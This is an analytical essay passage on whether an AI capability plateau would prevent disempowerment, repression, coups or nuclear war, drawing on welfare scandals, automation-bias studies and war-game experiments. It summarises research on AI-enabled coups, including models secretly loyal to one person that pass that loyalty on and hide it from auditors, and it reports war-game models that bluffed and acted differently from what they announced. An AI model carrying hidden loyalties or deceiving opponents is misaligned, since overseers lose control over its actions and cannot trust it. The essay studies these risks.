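The full version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs very capable AI. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed co-author David Duvenaud about it, referred in his summary to AI that can do all the work a human can. A plateau at the level of late 2026 would probably keep AI from becoming that capable.

Suppose a state gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. If AI takes over 30% of paid work and the state replaces the lost money by taxing AI companies, wage taxes still provide 35% of its revenue, so the state can't ignore its workers. If AI takes over 95% of the work, wage taxes provide only 2.5%.

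AI could weaken human influence before it replaces people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, they could still drive out people who work without AI. The humans in those teams would keep their jobs but have less say in the results.

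Relying on a machine's judgment requires even less capability, because an official only has to accept its output. Officials have done that with software far simpler than a chatbot.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2016 Australia automated its search for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The computer took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

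Suppose a student claimed benefits while earning nothing for the first half of the year, then earned A$26,000 from a job in the second half. The computer would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the 13 fortnights in which she had correctly reported no income. It would calculate a debt, and she would have to prove that she didn't owe it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Automation increased the number of such discrepancies handled from about 20,000 a year, when staff checked them, to about 20,000 a week.

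Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. Recipients could appeal, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method several times. His rulings were unpublished and not binding in other cases, and the department kept using the method without appealing against them. Legal aid lawyers eventually took a case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It repaid the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A later royal commission heard of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

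The Dutch scandal involved a model that learned from data. From 2013 the tax authority used it to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but the model's output didn't include the reasons for a score.

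People made the consequences much worse. Officials applied the law so strictly that a parent who had made a small mistake might have to repay a whole year's benefit, and repayments over several years often came to tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. Parents could object, but the authority took years to answer and withheld documents, and the highest administrative court supported the strict reading of the law until October 2019. One of the authority's lawyers had warned in 2017 that it was acting unlawfully. Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents eventually forced an inquiry, and the government resigned in January 2021, but compensation took years longer.

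Ministers in both countries wanted to recover money, so the software was only part of the cause. Better AI might even have helped, since a current chatbot could easily explain why averaging a student's income is wrong. But an institution can evidently harm hundreds of thousands of people by trusting software far below L, which counts against premise 4. A sceptic can fairly answer that neither case killed millions and that people stopped both, though this took a little over three years in Australia and at least six in the Netherlands.

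### How readily people follow AI advice

Recent experiments suggest that people often fail to correct AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, worked on six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was correct. Some of the gap may arise because the first group had correct advice on fewer cases, not because the errors misled them.

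Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this problem by including people who worked alone. Participants solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to be right or wrong. Those with the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

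On those figures, consulting the chatbot improves accuracy on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 21 points. It is therefore sensible for an institution to rely on such a system, which makes the practice hard to resist. But its staff will be worse at catching the remaining mistakes than if they worked alone.

These were short tests with low stakes, and people can follow advice without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* likewise notes that people defer to doctors and mechanics without losing control of their lives. It examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were at risk of distorted beliefs or of acting against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. However, users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a company that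 trained its models to please users could make the problem worse. Zvi relays an Anthropic study of 2,000 users in which people's sense of their own capabilities fell slightly over six months, especially among young adults. The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades and with people still in control.

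Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the delay between an invention and its effects. Someone has to turn a model into a useful product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage takes time, and better models do little to speed up the later ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Since AI does good or harm only when people use it, each stage also gives them a chance to change course.

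They also think many of the limits on an AI system should be outside it. For example, a bank could let a model recommend a loan but not transfer the money, and the model couldn't remove that restriction by becoming more intelligent. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

None of this requires a plateau. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they criticise readers who became more sympathetic to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing. If they are right, people have a reason, independent of premise 1, not to expect gradual disempowerment.

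The weakest step in the argument is from slow adoption to lasting control. Electricity spread slowly, and now hardly any institution could function without it. Robodebt also shows that a government can expand a bad system quickly when the system replaces work the government already does. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that a gradual start doesn't prove AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

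In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as concentrated power and the erosion of trust matter more than sudden catastrophes. They don't claim that institutions will adapt without effort, and they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that the American government has a poor record of building resilience, because doing so involves passing laws, funding them and coordinating many agencies.

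### Objections to the disempowerment argument

Some critics accept that ordinary people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the original version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one critic observes that shareholders often know little about what their companies do but still receive the profits. If AI ran the companies, the owners would presumably stay rich and could decide what to do with the money. The critic therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people and asks for a concrete story in which even they lose it.

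One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if the critic's assumptions never completely failed. He expected the assumption about AI rights to start failing first. He also thought gradual disempowerment would make a takeover more likely. The critic still wanted the concrete story, which is reasonable. But if a few owners controlled everything, the rest of humanity would still be disempowered.

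Another objection is that if everyone had an AI that did what they wanted, they could ask it what was going wrong and how to stop it. A participant in the same discussion answers that people want contradictory things. Someone may want a good future but not want to hear that her religion or favourite politician is mistaken, and an AI that respects the second wish is still obeying her.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, protest and change the law. The two welfare scandals support his objection, since lawyers, journalists and politicians stopped the harm. But he also thinks the fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict.

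*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* criticises Kulveit and colleagues' thesis for assuming that institutions today are responsive enough to notice and correct problems. If they are not, the danger requires less additional AI than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), asks whether peaceful disempowerment might be good. The industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy, and few people regret that. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning, because the aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections but still missed out on most of the new wealth. The comparison is also incomplete, because other people gained the influence the aristocrats lost, and the aristocrats' children could join them. If AI systems gained the influence instead, whether this was good would depend on what they did with it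 and on whether their own interests count morally.

### What a plateau would do to reliance on AI

A plateau would give institutions time to adapt. Auditors could learn which cases a system tends to get wrong, and that knowledge would still be current a year later. Legislators could write rules for AI systems that would still be in use when the rules took effect. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, this extra time is a considerable advantage, though Vredenburgh is right that the danger can keep growing after capabilities stop improving.

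A plateau could also encourage institutions to rely more on AI. A hospital may hesitate to reorganise itself around a product that will be obsolete next year. Once AI stops changing, reorganising is a safer investment, just as factory owners eventually put up new buildings for electric motors. AI may also keep getting cheaper. After ten years without serious problems, a manager could cite that record to justify dismissing the last people able to do the work by hand.

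That record could be misleading. Suppose a system decides a million benefit claims a year with a 1% error rate that never improves. It would make 10,000 mistakes a year, but a reviewer who checks 50 cases a day would encounter a mistake once every two days on average. The reviewer would still be necessary but would get very little practice at overruling the system.

### What would make the loss permanent

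Sienicki and Sienicki say that permanent disempowerment means people lose influence over important decisions and permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. Australia and the Netherlands kept those means because parliaments and courts still had authority, the governments had money for compensation, and enough people understood the benefit rules to see that the decisions were wrong.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that institutions become less able to use human judgment each time they bypass it. People might keep their votes and official titles but lack the expertise to challenge a decision. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how software companies lose expertise this way. When AI does the work of junior staff, the company saves money immediately but later runs short of senior staff, because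 nobody has been learning the job.

Skills may also fade in people who already have them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the decline.

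Recovery takes longer when fewer experts remain. Suppose a welfare agency needs 1,000 caseworkers, and each experienced one can train two others every two years. If the agency kept 50 after automating, it would have enough again in six years, but if it kept five, it would need ten. If it kept none, nobody could teach the first newcomers, although old manuals and the AI might help. Keeping 50 caseworkers is a cheap precaution, but an agency under pressure to save money may not see a reason to pay for it.

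The people who expose mistakes also need to be independent of the system that makes them. The Dutch lawyer worked from her clients' own papers, and Carney read the Australian law for himself. If the agency, the tribunal, the lawyers and the newspapers all asked the same model whether a decision was fair, they could all repeat its mistake. A better model might eventually detect the mistake if AI were still improving, but during a plateau a person would have to find it.

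## Authoritarian rule and war

The officials behind Robodebt wanted to recover money, and the loss of human judgment was a side effect. A ruler could automate the same kind of work on purpose, to replace people who might refuse an order. Governments could also use AI against one another, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

### Why rulers need cooperation

No ruler can watch, censor and punish a whole population alone. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. A force that large is expensive and may not obey orders. That October, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

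Existing AI can do much of the work of surveillance. Suppose a government wanted to read 2,000 tokens of private messages a day from each of 16 million people. At 10 cents per million tokens, a realistic price for a small model, this would cost $3,200 a day. The same model could delete criticism before anyone saw it. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of people each day, officers would have to investigate 160,000 innocent people a day, so the government would still need a large police force or would have to punish people based on the software's output alone.

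A ruler could then automate enforcement. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI, the ruler could check every tax return and building permit of people who fund the opposition, find small violations and draft the penalties. Each penalty might be lawful, but the ruler's supporters would never be penalized.

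### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats. They then searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 purchases from facial-recognition companies by police and other security agencies.

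When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, it led security agencies to increase their purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest bought more AI. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on local politics. They identified the weather conditions that tended to accompany unrest, then checked whether those conditions had less effect on unrest where the police already had more AI.

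An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

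Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people afterwards, and a larger share of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. We would expect this if AI reduced a ruler's need for cooperation, though Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that within two years of its first security contract after local unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have. AI therefore strengthened the government, and the government's spending improved AI. A plateau would stop that spending from improving AI further, but the police would keep the systems they had. Since those systems date from before ChatGPT, premise 4 is false for repression. A sceptic can still reply that such repression is not by itself a catastrophe in the sense of millions of deaths.

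### What a coup would need

Soldiers who refuse orders protect democracies from coups as well as from massacres. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very small forces. Davidson and colleagues report that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A small force can win if the rest of the army doesn't resist, but soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because they expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution.

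Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. The head of an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass that loyalty on to the models they helped build, and eventually some of these would control weapons. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan and hack better than everyone else.

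In April 2025 they wrote that all of this depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed then. Models have improved much since, particularly at hacking, so the table gives rough judgements about the systems of late 2026.

| Step towards seizing power | Could late-2026 AI do it? |
|---|---|
| Watch opponents and enforce the law selectively | Yes, with some staff to act on the results |
| Forge messages or break into military communications, so that a coup seems certain to succeed | Possibly, against poorly protected systems |
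| Replace officials who might resign or leak | For routine work, but not for whole ministries |
| Hide a flexible secret loyalty from auditors and pass it on to later models | Probably not |
| Take over an army of robots by hacking it | No, because no country has such an army |
| Replace the soldiers needed to hold a capital | No |
| Design and build a private army in secret, without human workers | No |

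The forged messages deserve more attention than the robots because officers who think a coup has already succeeded have little reason to resist it. A plotter might then need only a few loyal battalions and an hour of confusion. This doesn't require better AI, and a skilled human hacker might manage it too.

A plateau would also make exclusive access harder to keep. Once other developers caught up, the opposition, the courts and the press would have AI about as good as the government's. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak worries that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. A plateau would give them time to close that gap, unless the executive used that time to weaken them.

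Developers might instead train AI to refuse to help with a power grab. Barak doubts that this would work, because a model on a classified network has only the information its users give it, whereas a soldier can go home, read the news and realise what his orders are for. He would rather use AI to monitor officials, since investigators could give it secret documents and then erase its memory. That seems feasible with existing models, but only if someone independent of the ruler runs the monitor.

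### Long rule and permanent rule

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, his allies turn on each other, the money runs out, the public revolts or another country intervenes. AI surveillance mainly helps against revolts and plots. If a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, and AI cuts that by a quarter, the same proportion by which it cut the effect of the weather in China, the yearly chance drops to 1.5%.

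| Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 1 in 590 million |
| 1.5% | 22% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting a dictatorship's yearly chance of falling by a quarter makes it much more likely to last a century, but permanent rule requires a yearly chance close to zero. Davidson and colleagues cite an argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly everything people can, could make a dictatorship permanent by preserving the ruler's goals after his death and acting on them indefinitely. Such AI would have to govern, fight and maintain its own hardware without relying on people who might change their minds. They add that outsiders could still bring down a regime that controlled only one country.

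Late-2026 AI is far from being able to do this. A plateau would therefore protect strongly against permanent tyranny, but not against a tyranny that outlives everyone now under it. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, also rates stable worldwide totalitarianism as fairly implausible and considers war the bigger threat. He says his ratings are based on intuition, and they concern AI more powerful than today's.

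### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works if a country that suffers a surprise attack can still strike back. Governments therefore hide some of their missiles in submarines or on trucks that keep moving. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, based on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. They warned that by 2040 AI could undermine deterrence by finding these missiles, or merely by making a government fear that its rival could find them.

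An attacker would need extraordinary accuracy to destroy all of a rival's mobile launchers. Suppose a country has 40 of them and its rival has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, four launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying all 40 would be only 1.5%. If the chance for each launcher were 99%, the chance of destroying all 40 would rise to 67%, which would still leave the attacker with a one-in-three risk of losing at least one city.

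In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will make such an attack possible soon, because physical limits would remain, such as seawater blocking radar, and the threatened country could take countermeasures, such as building decoys. But since these obstacles don't come from limits in AI, a plateau in AI wouldn't rule out such an attack. More satellites and cheap underwater sensors could supply better data to the same models.

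AI could also affect how much time leaders have to decide how to respond to an attack. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. Software that recognised an attack sooner would give a president more time to think. But it could also encourage generals to plan for a faster response, leaving nobody time to question the software.

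False alarms have come close to causing disaster without AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. A modern AI model might avoid that mistake, but nobody can train it on examples of a real nuclear attack. An officer who had seen the model be right for years might also be less willing than Petrov to overrule it.

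*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader can make the final decision and still depend on an AI model to assess the situation and list the options.

### Language models in war games

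In an early test of what such a model might recommend, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all five models tested in that experiment were prone to sudden escalation, with no predictable pattern. Those models are now long out of date.

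Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides moved at the same time. A model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

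The models bluffed and treated nuclear weapons as an ordinary option, though full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. In 21 games, no model chose to concede or withdraw. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75% of those with a time limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, then became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack. This is worrying if AI also shortens the time leaders have to decide in a real crisis.

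Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered several versions of each, five times per version, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to avoid escalation altogether.

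The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to the same crisis question agreeing only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models became more aggressive when given sentences stressing the threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike.

These experiments are poor predictors of war. The models had little to lose and may have imitated the dramatic crises in their training data. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of answers and had no correct answer to compare their choices with. Officials, allies and leaders' fear of dying would also restrain a real government. Human players are a better comparison. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

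The results give a good reason not to treat a single answer from a model as expert advice. After a plateau, though, military staff would have time to learn when the model's advice was erratic.

### Autonomous weapons

Some weapons already complete an attack without a person guiding them. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's radio link just before it reaches its target. With newer software, the operator selects the target and the drone steers itself for the last stretch. In a report for the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The software runs on a small computer inside the drone and requires nothing close to frontier AI.

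People still choose most targets, and they launch, supply and repair the drones. A 2023 American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a nonbinding resolution to hold further United Nations talks on such weapons. Russia voted against it.

Keeping a person involved doesn't help much if that person has almost no time to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot the plane down, killing both airmen. Nobody retaliated because Britain and the United States were allies, but the same mistake over the Taiwan Strait could start a war.

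### Whether a plateau would calm rivalry

Part of the danger comes from the belief that whoever builds the best AI first will dominate everyone else. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be three times as bad as a war. It would then prefer war if it thought the chance of domination was above one in three. If everyone expected AI to stay at its present level, that chance would be close to zero, and governments would have little temptation to attack a rival's data centres.

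A plateau would also tend to leave the great powers with similar AI. Cappelen and colleagues observe that deterrence depends on the two sides having roughly comparable power. They are writing about people and superintelligent AI, but the point also applies to two countries. Deterrence is probably the sceptic's best argument about this route to catastrophe.

However, governments would have to believe in the plateau. For several years, nobody could tell whether progress had stopped for good or only paused, and a rival might be hiding a better model. The race could still cause a nuclear war during those years, as Cappelen and colleagues concede.

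Countries with similar AI models would not immediately have similar armies. A country that put AI into its weapons sooner might have an advantage for five or ten years and know that it would then lose it. Its leaders could decide to settle a dispute by force while they were still ahead. Later, both sides might have thousands of fast weapons with known faults, and no better models to fix them. They could agree on rules for using these weapons, but each side would have to trust the other to follow them in a crisis.

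Nuclear war was possible long before AI, so only the risk that AI adds should count. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5% a year without AI and 0.55% with it. Over thirty years, the total rises from about 14% to 15%. Even a small increase is serious because so many people could die. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. About three billion would survive, so this would be a catastrophe but not extinction. If every nuclear war were that bad, the extra risk in this example would amount to over 60 million expected deaths.
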